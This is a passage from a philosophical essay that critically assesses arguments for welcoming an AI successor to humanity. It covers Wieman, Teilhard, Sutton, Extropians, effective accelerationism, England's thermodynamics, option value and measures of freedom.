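According to *Sharing a Vague Vision* (1991), Wieman began teaching at the University of Chicago Divinity School in 1927, partly to explain Whitehead to his colleagues. The speculative account of God in *Process and Reality* made him less enthusiastic about Whitehead. According to *Added on Like Dome and Spire*, he wanted an idea of God that people could use in practice. In *The Source of Human Good* (1946) he identified God with a natural process, the *creative event*. Martin Luther King Jr. examined this idea in his doctoral dissertation, *A Comparison of the Conceptions of God* (1955).

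Wieman distinguished *creative good*, the process that yields good things, from *created goods*, the things it yields, whether useful or good for their own sake. The process has four parts, which tend to occur together. Suppose a carpenter learns sign language from a deaf neighbour. First, he becomes aware of meanings that were hers, such as how much a lip-reader depends on where the light falls. Over weeks alone in his workshop, he combines them with what he already knew. He then notices things in every room that he could not have noticed before. Finally, the two understand each other well enough to correct each other, and a community has grown. Wieman's own example was the group around Jesus, whose members, he thought, remade one another in this way.

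His case for devotion to the process can be set out as follows:

1. Every created good is good only in some conditions. A rule that once protected people may later trap them.
2. Creative good is good in all conditions, and it can replace created goods that no longer serve.
3. Only something good in all conditions deserves unlimited devotion.
4. So people should give their ultimate devotion to creative good, and to no created good.

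Wieman blames the chief tragedies of history on people who put a created good in place of the creative good. A successor that secured a fixed set of goods forever would make this error across galaxies. The expansion criterion uses much the same reasoning to choose a successor.

Wieman also addressed how people can consent to a future whose values they can't foresee. According to King, he thought people can't aim at a truly new good in advance, because reaching it changes what they aim at. They can remove obstacles and provide good conditions, as a gardener chooses where to plant a tree but doesn't do the growing. Beyond that, they have to trust the process, even if it leads them to "love what now we hate".

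This trust depends on the second premise, which is doubtful. A man who joins a violent sect may learn new meanings from its members, make them his own, see the world transformed and feel closer to the other members than he ever has to anyone. All four parts of the creative event seem to be there. Wieman could reply that the sect has narrowed the man's community by cutting him off from everyone outside it. But if Wieman calls a transformation creative only when it turns out well, we need some other standard to tell which transformations to trust. The convert can't easily apply one, because joining the sect has changed his standards too.

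It is also unclear why the source of good should matter more than the goods it produces. King reports that Wieman gave creative good infinite worth and held that no amount of past good could make up for blocking it. That makes sense if the future holds far more good than the past. But then the process matters because of the goods it will produce, and a process that produced only worthless things would deserve no devotion.

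Wieman, however, counted novelty as growth only when new meanings connected with old ones and deepened a community. The shuffling successor's lonely enthusiasts never achieve this. For him, an activity has value only if some living consciousness can enjoy it or suffer from it, so a civilisation of unfeeling machines would have none. He also distinguished the creative event from evolution, pointing out that evolution includes a great deal of decay, conflict and mutual destruction, and that evils have survived while good things have perished.

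### Evolution as a direction to follow

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin did look to evolution for guidance. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, finished around 1940 and published in 1955, after his death, he argued that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. Life arose from rock, thought arose from life, and thinking beings now cover the Earth with a layer of communicating minds that he called the *noosphere*. He expected these minds to converge on the *Omega Point*, a final union with God in which each person would become more fully himself. The biologist Peter Medawar, reviewing the book in 1961, thought most of it was nonsense dressed up as metaphysics. Teilhard's view of how history should go also conflicts with the expansion criterion. The Omega Point completes the process, so a strict defender of endless widening would have to count it as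 a failure.

Julian Huxley wrote a friendly introduction to the English edition, although he did not believe in a personal God. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in 1943, he said that it is right to realise ever new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake, and right to respect human individuality. Apart from the concern for individuals, this is nearly the expansion criterion. In 1957 he used the word "transhumanism" for the belief that the human species can transcend itself. His grandfather, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, also accepted that humans had evolved by natural selection, but he drew the opposite lesson in his 1893 Romanes Lecture, arguing that ethical progress depends on fighting the cosmic process instead of imitating it.

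The futurist John Smart offers a more recent version of the idea in an essay for the website Centauri Dreams. Smart thinks the universe has both predictable processes, like an embryo's growth, and processes full of accidents, like the evolution of species. He also thinks every surviving civilisation goes through similar stages, including a change from biological to machine life. He believes that networks of minds become more ethical as they become more complex, so postbiological life would be kinder than we are. Faggella interviewed him for the "Worthy Successor" series, and according to the notes to Faggella's *John Smart*, he compares AGI with the emergence of cells or brains.

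Smart admits that there is little science to prove or disprove these beliefs. His comparison with embryos is also weak. An embryo develops predictably because natural selection has acted on countless earlier embryos. We know of only one universe, so the comparison holds only if universes also reproduce, which Smart suggests but nobody has observed. A reader objected that Western civilisation took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart answered that Rome's particular organisations fell, but the wider network hardly did. That may be true, but it means that people could be killed or enslaved in large numbers while the network went on improving.

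The computer scientist Richard Sutton divides cosmic history into ages of particles, stars, replicators and design. Replicators are living things, which reproduce without understanding how their offspring work, as human parents do. In the age of design, makers understand what they make and can change it deliberately. Today's AI systems don't fit this description well, since their developers train them without knowing in detail how they work.

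Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. His premises are that humanity has no single point of view on how the world should go and nobody can enforce one, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. The first premise is weaker than it looks, because countries have managed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without agreeing on much else. The last premise fits relations between species better than relations between people, since clever people often work for less clever ones.

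Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion only predicts what will happen. Sutton thinks we should be proud to bring about the age of design, but he also told Patel that whether we celebrate the AIs as our offspring or dread them as strangers seems to be our choice. If it is, cosmic history doesn't settle which view we should take.

### From a trend to a duty

Inferring a duty from a cosmic trend requires the further premise that we ought to continue trends of this kind. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1740 that writers often move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The premise isn't plausible in general. The Sun has been growing brighter for billions of years and will eventually boil the oceans, but nobody has a duty to speed this up. More than 99 per cent of all species that ever lived have died out, and that gives us no reason to drive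 the rest to extinction.

If only trends towards *good* things deserve our help, as a defender will say, then we should help because those things are good, and the trend adds nothing to the argument. Calling the trend inevitable doesn't give us a reason to help either. If nothing we do can stop succession, we have no duty to bring it about, just as we have no duty to make the tide come in. If we can stop it, we still have to decide whether to. The trend also depends on what one chooses to track, since writers who track energy use or entropy arrive at other duties.

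A trend can still be evidence that better kinds of experience lie ahead. But, as with the horseshoe crab, someone has to show that the later results were better and that AI would continue the same process.

Process ethicists would question the gap between fact and value on which Hume's objection relies. In *A genuine ethical universe*, Henning builds his ethics on Whitehead's claim that nothing exists without value, and concludes that we have obligations towards everything, not only people. In a later book, *Value, Beauty, and Nature*, he returns to the charge that such views illegitimately derive values from facts. If he is right about value, a full description of the lamb's terror already includes its badness. This answers one form of Hume's worry, but it gives no special authority to trends, because the value lies in the separate occasions and a long trend is only as good as the occasions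 that make it up. The answer also requires us to accept that something like feeling goes on in every electron, which most philosophers doubt.

Although Henning named his book *The Ethics of Creativity*, his central rule concerns beauty. It requires each of us to bring about "the greatest possible universe of beauty, value, and importance" that the situation allows. Following the rule might mean inventing a new art or leaving a marsh undrained. But it could also require humans to make way for a successor with richer experiences, if the two could not live side by side. Someone who agreed that the successor's experiences would be more beautiful than ours could then reach Faggella's conclusion without appealing to cosmic history.

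## Can progress or energy use stand in for value?

Henning's rule works only if somebody can judge which of two experiences is richer. Two movements popular among technologists chose a simpler standard, a direction in which things should keep moving. The Extropians of the 1990s wanted more *extropy*, their word for intelligence, vitality and the drive to improve. Effective accelerationists, who appeared online in 2022, want civilisation to capture and use ever more energy. Neither movement asks for a fixed set of goods, so either direction might seem to let us judge successors without appraising each new value they create.

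### The Extropians' search for a definition

The philosopher Max More published the first version of his Extropian principles in 1990 and revised them until 2003. His definition of extropy changed along the way:

| Version | What extropy measures | Opening principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, growth | Boundless Expansion |
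| 1998 | Intelligence, information, order, vitality, capacity for improvement | Perpetual Progress |
| 2003 | Intelligence, functional order, vitality, capacity and drive for improvement | Perpetual Progress |

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) called extropy a "measure" of eight things, and a reader named Lyle Burkhead asked what its units were. More (1996), replying on the Extropians' mailing list, admitted that it had none. He hadn't meant extropy as the exact opposite of entropy, and he didn't think anyone could measure it scientifically as a whole. He also dropped "experience" from the list, agreeing that there was no reason to seek experience as such. Limiting it to experience "of extropic kinds" would have made the definition partly circular. The expansion criterion has the same problem, since it asks for a wider range of experiences without identifying the ones worth having.

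By 1998, the definition had also dropped diversity and opportunity and added "improvement". The shuffling successor could score well on information, diversity and growth under the 1996 definition. It would do badly under the 2003 one, because a devotee of 4,018 is no improvement on a devotee of 4,017. But we can say this only because we already have some idea of what counts as better. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) describes extropy as a metaphor for everything that contributes to our flourishing, which makes flourishing the real standard. In another message to the list, More remarked that a person who becomes excellent at vicious destruction is not obviously extropic. He was surely right, but he was judging what the change led to as well as how large it was.

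*Perpetual progress* means removing one limit after another, including limits on intelligence and lifespan, with no final state in view. Max More contrasted utopia, which he saw as static perfection, with "extropia", a set of goals that recede as people approach them. *Self-transformation* applies the same idea to a single life, in which a person keeps re-examining herself and uses whatever helps, from critical thinking to brain implants. The happiness successor would achieve neither perpetual progress nor self-transformation.

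Individual choice limits all of this. The 1996 version rejects coercion even for "the good of the whole". *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) added a principle of self-direction, under which people decide for themselves whether and how to change. More would let them join strict communities with rigid hierarchies, as long as they were free to leave. He also regarded present humans as a transitional stage, but the posthumans he hoped for were people who had chosen to alter themselves. An AI that took over without consent would break his principles, however much extropy it then produced.

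Thomas (2025), in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, objects that More's "extropia" stands only for linear progress through accumulating knowledge and power, not for many different futures. This seems to me half right about More's definition and mostly wrong about his politics. Extropy comes in degrees, so it ranks societies on one scale, and a village that prefers its present way of life has less of it than a laboratory town. But More gives nobody the right to force the village to change. His pluralism comes from his respect for choice, and without that respect extropy would give a successor a reason to override the villagers.

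Energy was secondary in this philosophy, though Max More expected intelligence to need ever more of it and challenged Burkhead to try going to the stars on a small energy budget. Effective accelerationists made energy central.

### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a tweet in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded the chip company Extropic. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out what they called a physics-first view of the movement in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. A supporter writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* says e/acc is about everything the Extropians used to discuss on their mailing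 lists.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy. *Free energy* is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sugar or a wound spring. *Entropy* measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe, and it rises when free energy turns into waste heat. The two writers think the universe's preference for such futures explains why living things copy themselves, since more copies use up free energy faster, and that intelligence helps by finding new sources of it. In their view, firms and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence that directs resources to whichever uses them best. They say effective accelerationists should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

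*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also claims no particular allegiance to biology. Most free energy lies beyond Earth, and the notes expect that consciousness will have to move into non-biological substrates to reach it. They tell readers not to worry that the machines might be "zombies", meaning intelligent but without experience, because zombies would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. The notes offer no evidence for this disadvantage. If it were real, competition would fill the universe with beings that value things, and nobody would have to check whether the machines had experiences.

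More shared much of this vision, but he would have disliked the faith in a process of adaptation that Beff Jezos and bayeslord attribute to e/acc. He warned that faith in an external force makes people passive. He envisioned a future in which people choose what to become, whereas in theirs competition determines which kinds of mind remain.

A trend creates no duty by itself, as the previous section explained. It is also doubtful that this argument has the kind of trend it needs.

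### What England's inequality establishes

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he wrote on self-replication. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, began from the fact that the basic laws of motion work equally well in reverse. A film of two colliding molecules looks normal when played backwards, but a film of a breaking egg doesn't. His derivation connects the two cases:

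1. Take one exact path that a system might follow from one microscopic arrangement to another while it sits in surroundings at a steady temperature. If the path releases heat *Q*, then it is e^(β*Q*) times as likely as its exact reverse, where β is one divided by the temperature in suitable units. The physicist Gavin Crooks had already proved this.
2. Group the arrangements into conditions that an observer can recognise, such as I, "one bacterium in broth", and II, "two bacteria in broth".
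3. Average over every path from I to II. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the exact equation for single paths becomes an inequality for the groups.

The result is:

> β⟨*Q*⟩ + Δ*S* ≥ ln [ π(I→II) / π(II→I) ]

The left side is the average total rise in entropy, made up of the heat released to the surroundings and the change in entropy inside the system. The right side compares the probability of going forward with the probability of going back. If one bacterium is a thousand times more likely to become two than two are to turn back into one, the change must produce at least ln 1000, or about 6.9, units of entropy. If both directions are equally likely, the minimum is zero, which is the ordinary second law of thermodynamics. This part is sound. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived it from different assumptions in *Biology and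 nonequilibrium* (2015) and found that it rested on serious physical ideas.

England then applied it to *self-replicators*, things that make copies of themselves. If each one makes copies at rate *g* and breaks down into its ingredients at rate δ, then each copying must produce at least ln(*g*/δ) units of entropy. He estimated that copying an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction provides about 10. DNA lasts for some 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16, which the same reaction can't provide.

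In the 2012 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England made a similar estimate for the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A dividing cell gives off less than three times the minimum heat, so a cell that gave off half as much would be close to the physical limit. He took this as a sign of the bacterium's efficiency, which would be surprising if evolution had shaped it to waste energy.

Even the formula for replicators has a serious flaw. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended it from one replicator to a population of *n*. The minimum entropy production then becomes ln(*g*/δ) + ln *n*, which rises without limit as the population grows, although building one replicator from its ingredients produces a finite amount of entropy. So no real replicator can both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates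 per head, because whatever helps to make copies also helps to unmake them.

Bacteria die at a roughly steady rate, but they break down into waste, not back into sugar and oxygen. This is a separate process from copying, and no universal law links their rates. Kolchinsky puts the real death rate of *E. coli*, about one cell in 2,000 per generation, into the formula and gets a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. The cell actually produces about 330 billion. The minimum is less than the energy from splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, so we learn almost nothing from it about how bacteria live.

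### Why a minimum does not pick winners

England's inequality gives the least entropy that a change must produce. It doesn't follow that producing more entropy brings about a greater change, and the inequality doesn't determine which changes happen.

The "exponential" favour that Beff Jezos and bayeslord describe does have a source in the physics. Suppose a system can go from arrangement *i* to either *j* or *k*. Dividing the equation for one by the equation for the other gives:

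> π(*i*→*j*) / π(*i*→*k*) = [ π(*j*→*i*) / π(*k*→*i*) ] × e^(β(*Q*ⱼ − *Q*ₖ))

If the move to *j* releases 10 more units of heat than the move to *k*, the last factor is about 22,000, so *j* would be that many times more likely than *k* if the return journeys were equally likely. But if a high energy barrier makes the return journey from *j* a million times less likely than the one from *k*, then *j* is about 45 times less likely than *k*, despite the extra heat. A sealed can of petrol can sit in a garage for years, even though burning it would release a lot of heat, because nothing takes the petrol over the barrier.

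England says that a replicator that releases more heat, with everything else equal, has the *potential* to grow faster. He adds that a replicator that is simpler or wears out sooner doesn't have to release as much heat to grow, so fragile RNA may outgrow durable DNA while releasing less. Heat can also be waste. If two bacteria eat the same sugar and one loses more of the energy as heat, that one has less left for building copies.

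The phrase "dissipative adaptation" comes from England's later work on matter that an outside force, such as light or shaking, keeps pushing. Such matter can settle into shapes that absorb energy from the force well, but it doesn't always. In 2021 England and several colleagues reported in *Science* that a swarm of small flapping robots spent most of its time in arrangements where the motion jostled it least. Neither result would support a general law that the universe tends toward whatever uses the most energy.

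Beff Jezos and bayeslord make a better point about variety than about energy. They cite the geneticist R. A. Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within a population, and conclude that a civilisation should protect its variety to stay adaptable. This is as close as they come to the expansion criterion. However, the competition they trust also uses up variety. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three. The first type falls to a quarter of the population in the next generation, then to a tenth, then to under 4 per cent. Average fitness rises quickly at first, then levels off because little variety is left. Only a supply of new types can keep the process going, and the theorem doesn't cover where they come from or whether they are any good.

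### Hair dryers and black holes

Even if we simply decide to value energy use, we have to choose what to measure. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed *energy rate density*, the energy that flows through a thing each second, divided by its mass. He offered it as a measure of complexity, and it ranks the objects he had most in mind in the order a believer in cosmic progress would hope for. The first four figures below are his, rounded. The last two are simple arithmetic, using England's heat figures for the bacterium.

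| Object | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| A plant | 0.09 |
| A human body | 2 |
| Modern society | 50 |
| *E. coli* dividing every 20 minutes | about 1,300 |
| A 1,500-watt hair dryer weighing half a kilogram | 3,000 |

Per kilogram, society's energy flow is 250,000 times the Sun's, and a hair dryer's is 60 times society's. The figure for society also depends on which mass we count. Chaisson divides the world's energy use by the mass of human bodies alone. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel estimated in 2020 that buildings, roads, machines and other human-made things weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including them lowers society's figure to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, less than a plant's.

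Measuring total entropy gives a much stranger result. Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver estimated in 2010 that the observable universe contains about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ units of entropy, nearly all of it in the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. All the stars together account for about 10⁸¹. Black holes dominate because their entropy grows with the square of their mass, so doubling the mass quadruples the entropy.

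A successor could capture all the Sun's light for the Sun's whole life, run a civilisation on it, and release the waste heat at the temperature of deep space. That would produce about 4 × 10⁶⁶ units of entropy. Crushing the Sun into a black hole would produce about 10⁷⁷, more than 20 billion times as much. Dropping the Sun into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has some four million times the Sun's mass, would produce even more, about 10⁸⁴.

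A maximiser of entropy would build the largest black holes it could. It might keep minds as engineers while there were stars left to move, but it would then put them into the black holes too. A maximiser of energy rate density might cover planets in simple devices that use a lot of power for their mass, such as hair dryers. Both successors would fail the expansion criterion, and I suspect nearly everyone who calls themselves an effective accelerationist would reject them too.

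### Growth as a sign of value

A supporter can fairly reply that nobody in the movement advocates making black holes. The 2022 statement refers to converting free energy into entropy in one place and into "utility" in another, and it urges people to seek energy beyond the solar system in order to *maintain* life and intelligence. That makes energy a means, and life and intelligence the things worth having. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Beff on similar grounds, reporting that he does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. The commenter thinks the real disagreement between Beff and his critics is about whether markets tend to keep AI aligned with what people want.

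This is a much better position, because it treats growth as evidence of value rather than as the definition of value. It is plausible for human societies up to a point. When people freely buy refrigerators and medicines, rising energy use partly reflects what they wanted, and when very poor countries use more energy, fewer children usually die. Energy use is weaker evidence of value among rich countries. Japan uses about half as much energy per person as the United States, and its people live more than five years longer.

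Growth is even weaker evidence of value for an AI successor, because it indicates value only while beings with values make the choices. If unconscious machines trade with each other and double their output every year, no one is better off. Growth also becomes less reliable evidence once somebody aims at it directly, just as smoke stops being evidence of fire once people use smoke machines. And any successor with large ambitions would gather energy, whatever it cared about, including the happiness successor, which would need the energy of whole galaxies.

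The dispute matters in practice because such ideas now reach well beyond internet forums. Thomas argues that the wider family of views that look to technology to overcome every human limit has become highly influential in the largest technology companies and the United States government. Someone in those circles who uses growth as evidence still has to say what it is evidence of. If it is evidence of consciousness, then a successor should be judged by whether it is conscious and how its life goes, and its energy use can't settle either question.

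## Are open possibilities worth having for their own sake?

A conscious successor whose life goes well could still fail the expansion criterion, because the criterion also requires more and more things to become possible. Someone might want this because of what the new possibilities lead to, or because they think it good that a possibility exists even if nobody ever takes it up. The first view rests on a precise theory that economists developed for decisions about wild land.

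### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving an area of wilderness and developing it when nobody yet knows how large the benefits will be. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. If people preserve a valley, they can still build a dam there after finding that hardly anyone cares about it, but once they build the dam, they can't get back what the valley held, even if they later find they badly wanted it. A planner who expects to learn more therefore has an extra reason to preserve the valley for now, even if she doesn't mind taking risks.

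Economists call the size of this reason *quasi-option value*, though many writers say option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only where uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together. Commitments can be irreversible for ordinary reasons, as when a fishing fleet is hard to convert to another use.

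Suppose a town council is choosing between two permanent uses of a site. One is certain to be worth 5. The other is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0. The council can also wait a year, at a loss of 1, and by then a survey will have shown whether the second use is worth 20 or 0.

1. If the council commits now, it should take the uncertain use, which is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 on average.
2. If it waits, then half the time it learns that the uncertain use is worth 20 and takes it. The other half of the time it learns that the use is worthless and takes the 5. That averages 12.5, or 11.5 after the cost of waiting.

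So the council should wait. But this depends entirely on what it can learn:

| Situation | Commit now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, and the survey will settle the matter | 10 | 11.5 |
| Even odds, and there is no survey | 10 | 9 |
| The council already knows that the uncertain use is worth 20 | 20 | 19 |
| The council already knows that the uncertain use is worth 0 | 5 | 4 |

The council has the same two options in every row. In the last three, keeping both open loses 1. The option value in the first row is 2.5, the gap between waiting with a survey and waiting without one. The survey improves the council's result by only 1.5, because without it the council would have committed and got 10. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that these two quantities are distinct.

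The council doesn't have to be certain before it commits. Let *P* be the chance that the uncertain use is worth 20. Waiting is worthwhile only if *P* is between about 7 and 80 per cent, because outside that range the survey would change the decision too rarely to justify its cost. The answer also has to come soon enough. If each year of waiting brings only a 40 per cent chance of an answer, the expected wait is two and a half years, and the cost of waiting cancels the whole benefit.

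Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whatever anyone does to the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". But people often learn only by trying. A town can't find out whether it would enjoy trams by waiting another year, and people are unlikely to discover what a new kind of mind finds worthwhile without making one. In such cases the instrumental argument supports trying new things, which is some help to the expansion criterion. However, the trials it supports are small ones that people can stop, and it is far from clear that anyone could decently undo the creation of a conscious mind.

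### Keeping humanity's options open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the whole species. In a 2013 paper he argued for a rule he calls *Maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Part of his case is that we may be badly confused about what is good. If so, preserving and improving our ability to recognise value and steer towards it has great option value, and extinction is bad partly because it closes every option.

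In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that Maxipok assumes most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. They think people can also affect how values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. The council in the example might survive but lose the ability to change its mind.

The *long reflection* is the most ambitious plan for using humanity's option value. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, which described it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before doing anything as momentous and irreversible as spreading to the stars. William MacAskill, the philosopher who introduced the idea in 2018, imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

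Such patience can make sense if the stakes are large enough. If the council loses a thousandth of a unit by waiting, instead of 1, it should wait for the survey even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the uncertain use is better. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, on utilitarian assumptions, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we would lose much more by waiting. In an article excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small, correlated choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Cars, for example, changed where most people in rich countries live, though nobody decided that they should. Preventing all such change for centuries, Hanson says, would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear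 war or pandemics. He seems to be right about this. People under a strictly enforced reflection would lose many of their own options so that their descendants could keep others, and an authority able to enforce it might never give up its power.

MacAskill's recent *Better Futures*, written for the research organisation Forethought, avoids some of this problem. Its section on keeping our options open covers four measures: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. This approach differs from a general freeze. For example, a treaty on asteroid mining that lapses after thirty years would let people act now without binding everyone who comes later.

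Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes the broader aim as a stage that leaves a society well placed to reach an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. It compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. Preserving a wide variety of possible futures is one condition on its provisional list, along with low catastrophic risk, material abundance and fair chances for better arguments to win. It also calls for enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, so some options should close even on this view.

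Viatopia and the expansion criterion are easy to confuse because both oppose settling on a fixed vision of the good now. But viatopia is an intermediate stage. A society that passed through it, found the best possible future and stayed there forever would do exactly what MacAskill hopes for but fail the expansion criterion.

### Does reflection find things out or change people?

Torges's impression in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026) is that people in the field now take seriously the idea that the long reflection might last only weeks or months, because AI would speed up thinking. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, a post in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, gives a range from months, if human decision-makers defer to AI advisers, to thousands of years, if they insist on going through the whole process themselves.

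Torges thinks this confuses *learning*, which means coming to hold more accurate beliefs, with *becoming*, which means changing what one values and how one decides. AI can speed up learning a great deal, but it can't do someone's becoming for them. Suppose an AI simulates Torges many times and reports that, after enough reflection, he would want above all to maximise a particular crystalline structure. He doesn't want that now, and hearing the report doesn't make him want it. Different ways of reflecting might also lead to different results, and he would then have to choose among them.

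This affects how option value is calculated. The council's survey was useful because a value of 20 meant the same thing before and after it. But the crystalline structure would be worth 20 to Torges's reflective self and 0 to his present self, so nobody can calculate the value of waiting without first deciding whose scale to use. If there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants, they could provide the scale, and Torges accepts that AI might then speed up their discovery. But he points out that someone could learn such a fact and not care about it.

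The same difficulty is sharper with an AI successor, because the being that learns would not be human. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* reports that some people think futures in which AI successors make the decisions might be empty of what we care about, even if the successors do a lot of moral reflection. Because an option belongs to whoever will later get to choose, people who hold this view would consider humanity's options gone once a successor takes over, however many options the successor has.

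### Menus for an unknown self

The economist David Kreps offered a way to handle changing tastes in 1979. His chooser picks a menu today and a dish from it later, without knowing what she will feel like eating. Suppose she has two equally likely moods. In one, steak is worth 10 to her and fish 4. In the other, steak is worth 3 and fish 8. A restaurant that serves only steak is worth 6.5 to her on average, and one that serves only fish is worth 6. A restaurant that serves both is worth 9, because she can have whichever suits her mood. In general, the value of a menu *M* is

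> V(*M*) = Σₛ max U(*x*, *s*), with the maximum taken over the dishes *x* in *M*,

where *s* runs over her possible moods and U already allows for how likely each mood is.

Kreps proved that this formula fits anyone who meets two conditions. They never prefer a shorter menu to a longer one that contains it, and if adding certain dishes doesn't improve a menu, adding them doesn't improve any longer menu that contains it either. So we can't conclude that people who like having more options value them for their own sake, since they may only be unsure what they will want.

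In Kreps's formula, a dish adds to a menu's value only if it is the best one in some mood. If the restaurant adds an omelette that is worth 3 to the diner in the first mood and 2 in the second, the menu is still worth 9. The shuffling successor creates a great many options like the omelette, such as devotees of 4,017 and of 4,018, and they add no value by this formula.

Option value can matter a lot in practice when tastes change. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) found that uncertainty about future preferences can give powerful motives to conserve. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty has the same effect as discounting future benefits less steeply.

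Kreps's model also gives the defender of expansion a strong instrumental argument. If new valuers with unfamiliar tastes keep appearing, nobody ever finishes learning what will be wanted, so there is always a reason to keep options open. But in a successor civilisation, the successor decides whether such valuers appear. If it stopped creating them, its need for new options would shrink too. To say that it shouldn't stop, the defender has to hold that the new valuers are worth creating. The value of flexibility can't establish that, because it only gives a reason to prepare for valuers who are expected to appear.

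### Fasting, starving and the amount of freedom

The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek accepted the limits of the instrumental case, writing in 1960 that if people knew everything, including their own future wants, there would be little case for liberty. Many people find this defense of liberty too weak, because they would object to a government that took away everyone's choices even if it knew exactly what each person was going to choose.

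The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the best-known example. One person starves because there is no food. Another, with a full larder, fasts for religious or political reasons. They eat equally little, and their bodies may suffer the same damage, but their situations differ in a way that matters because the second person has the option to eat. We would miss this difference if we judged their lives only by their nutrition.

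It doesn't follow that the option has final value. The philosopher Gianfranco Pellegrino argues that freedom is an *enabler*. Some actions have value only if people perform them freely, but the freedom adds no further value of its own. This fits Sen's case well. A hunger strike is a protest only if the striker could eat, just as a present is generous only if the giver could have kept it. We admire the protest, which the available food makes possible. If someone went without food for no religious, political or other reason, it would be much harder to say what having food available adds to her life.

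Pellegrino argues against the philosopher Ian Carter, who defends a stronger view of freedom. As the philosopher Michael Garnett explains, Carter distinguishes between the *specific* value a liberty has as the liberty to do some particular thing, such as practise a religion or cross the street, and the *non-specific* value it has simply as liberty. Carter observes that people talk about having more or less freedom overall, which would be odd to care about if only the particular freedoms counted.

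That observation supports non-specific value, but not final value. People also care how much money they have without knowing what they'll buy, and money is the standard example of a thing with only instrumental value. Hayek's case for liberty likewise supports non-specific instrumental value. Final value requires the full thesis that Pellegrino attributes to Carter and rejects, that freedom has value independently of the actions it permits and of any other consequence.

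### Why three mild assumptions lead to counting

If freedom is good simply as freedom, there should be some way to tell who has more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) introduced three axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom they give. Stated in terms of ways to travel from a village to the nearest town, they are:

1. If there is only one way to travel, it doesn't matter which. A village with only a train has as much freedom of choice as a village with only a blue bus, namely none.
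2. Two ways are better than one. A train and a blue bus give more freedom than a train alone.
3. Adding the same new way to two villages that both lack it doesn't change which of them has more freedom.

Each axiom sounds harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, by number of options. Suppose one village has a train and a blue bus, and another has a bicycle and a ferry. By the first axiom, a train alone equals a ferry alone. By the third, adding the blue bus to both keeps them equal, so train and blue bus equals ferry and blue bus. In the same way, a blue bus alone equals a bicycle alone, and adding the ferry to both makes blue bus and ferry equal to bicycle and ferry. The two villages therefore have equal freedom. The same steps work for any two sets of equal size, and the second axiom makes larger sets better.

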